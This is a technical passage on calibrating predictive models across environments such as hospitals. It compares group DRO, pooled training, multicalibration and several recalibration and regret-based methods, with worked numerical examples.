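On CivilComments, group DRO started 8 points ahead of pooled training, but the lead disappeared after recalibration. In a two-class task, recalibration of this kind can change accuracy only by moving the cut-off between the classes, so much of group DRO's original advantage seems to have come from a better cut-off. The Camelyon17 results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points for the original model and 4.9 for CLOvE.

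If two hospitals have the same distribution of inputs but different event rates, a model that isn't given the patient's hospital can't be calibrated at both. Calibration requires the average prediction at each hospital to equal the event rate there, but the model's average prediction is the same at both. Wald and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the environment affects the label only through the model's inputs.

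#### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, a related idea from fairness research, requires a model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as women over 70 or smokers with diabetes. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Their algorithm finds a group and a range of predictions where predictions differ from outcomes on average, corrects those predictions, and repeats.

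Each correction also improves accuracy. Removing a 20-point gap for 5% of the population lowers the mean squared error by $0.05\times0.2^2=0.002$. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. Unlike worst-case training, this process does not have to make one group's probabilities less accurate to improve another's.

This is possible because the model can tell from the inputs who belongs to each group. Calibration across environments is a stronger requirement, since a model may have to meet it without knowing which hospital a patient comes from. Multicalibration is meant to protect known types of people within one population, whereas Wald and colleagues use differences between populations to find relations that should hold in a new one.

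### Can recalibration repair the damage?

Recalibrating separately in each environment would solve the two-rate problem, giving predictions of 10% in one environment and 50% in the other. This requires knowing the environment at test time and having enough outcomes from it to estimate the correction.

Sometimes knowing the event rate is enough to correct the predicted probabilities. If a model was trained with equal weight on sick and healthy patients, and 10% of a hospital's patients are ill, dividing the predicted odds by nine restores the correct scale. This brings a prediction of 32% back to 5%. The correction works only if sick patients look the same in training as at the hospital, and healthy patients do too. It also cannot restore ranking accuracy lost in training, as on CXRMultisite.

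Recalibration on pooled data needs no environment label at test time, but it can only correct the average. In the two-rate example, it changes the worst-case prediction from 50% to 30%, the same prediction that pooled training gives. The pooled error disappears, but each environment has an error of 20 points, and the largest risk rises from 0.693 to 0.780. A model with informative inputs loses less, because recalibration doesn't change how it ranks patients. If doctors adjust their cut-off to match the new scale, they can make the same decisions with probabilities that are right on average.

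The worst-case recalibration that Wald and colleagues tested doesn't solve the two-rate problem either. It compares raw squared errors, which include the label's own variance. At a prediction of 50%, the squared error is 0.25 in both environments. Any other prediction raises the error in the uncertain environment, so the method would leave the prediction at 50%. Subtracting each environment's label variance before taking the maximum would give 30%.

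Using regret in place of risk during training addresses this cause directly. If the baseline in each environment is the log loss of the true probabilities, a standard inequality (Pinsker's) gives

$$\text{calibration error in environment } e\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\text{regret in environment } e}$$

A model with low regret in every environment is therefore well calibrated in every environment. Low raw risk also implies good calibration, but raw risk can't be low where outcomes are uncertain. In the two-rate example, the largest regret of 0.102 limits the calibration error to at most 0.226, and the actual maximum is 0.215. Minimizing the largest regret spreads the unavoidable error across environments, but it can't remove a real conflict between them.

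Pfohl and colleagues tested an approximate version that subtracts the entropy of each group's overall event rate. This corrects for how common deaths are in each age group, but not for how well the inputs predict deaths. Among the versions of group DRO they applied to age groups, this one harmed calibration the least, and the one that set its weights by AUC harmed it the most. The corrected version still did not generally improve on pooled training.
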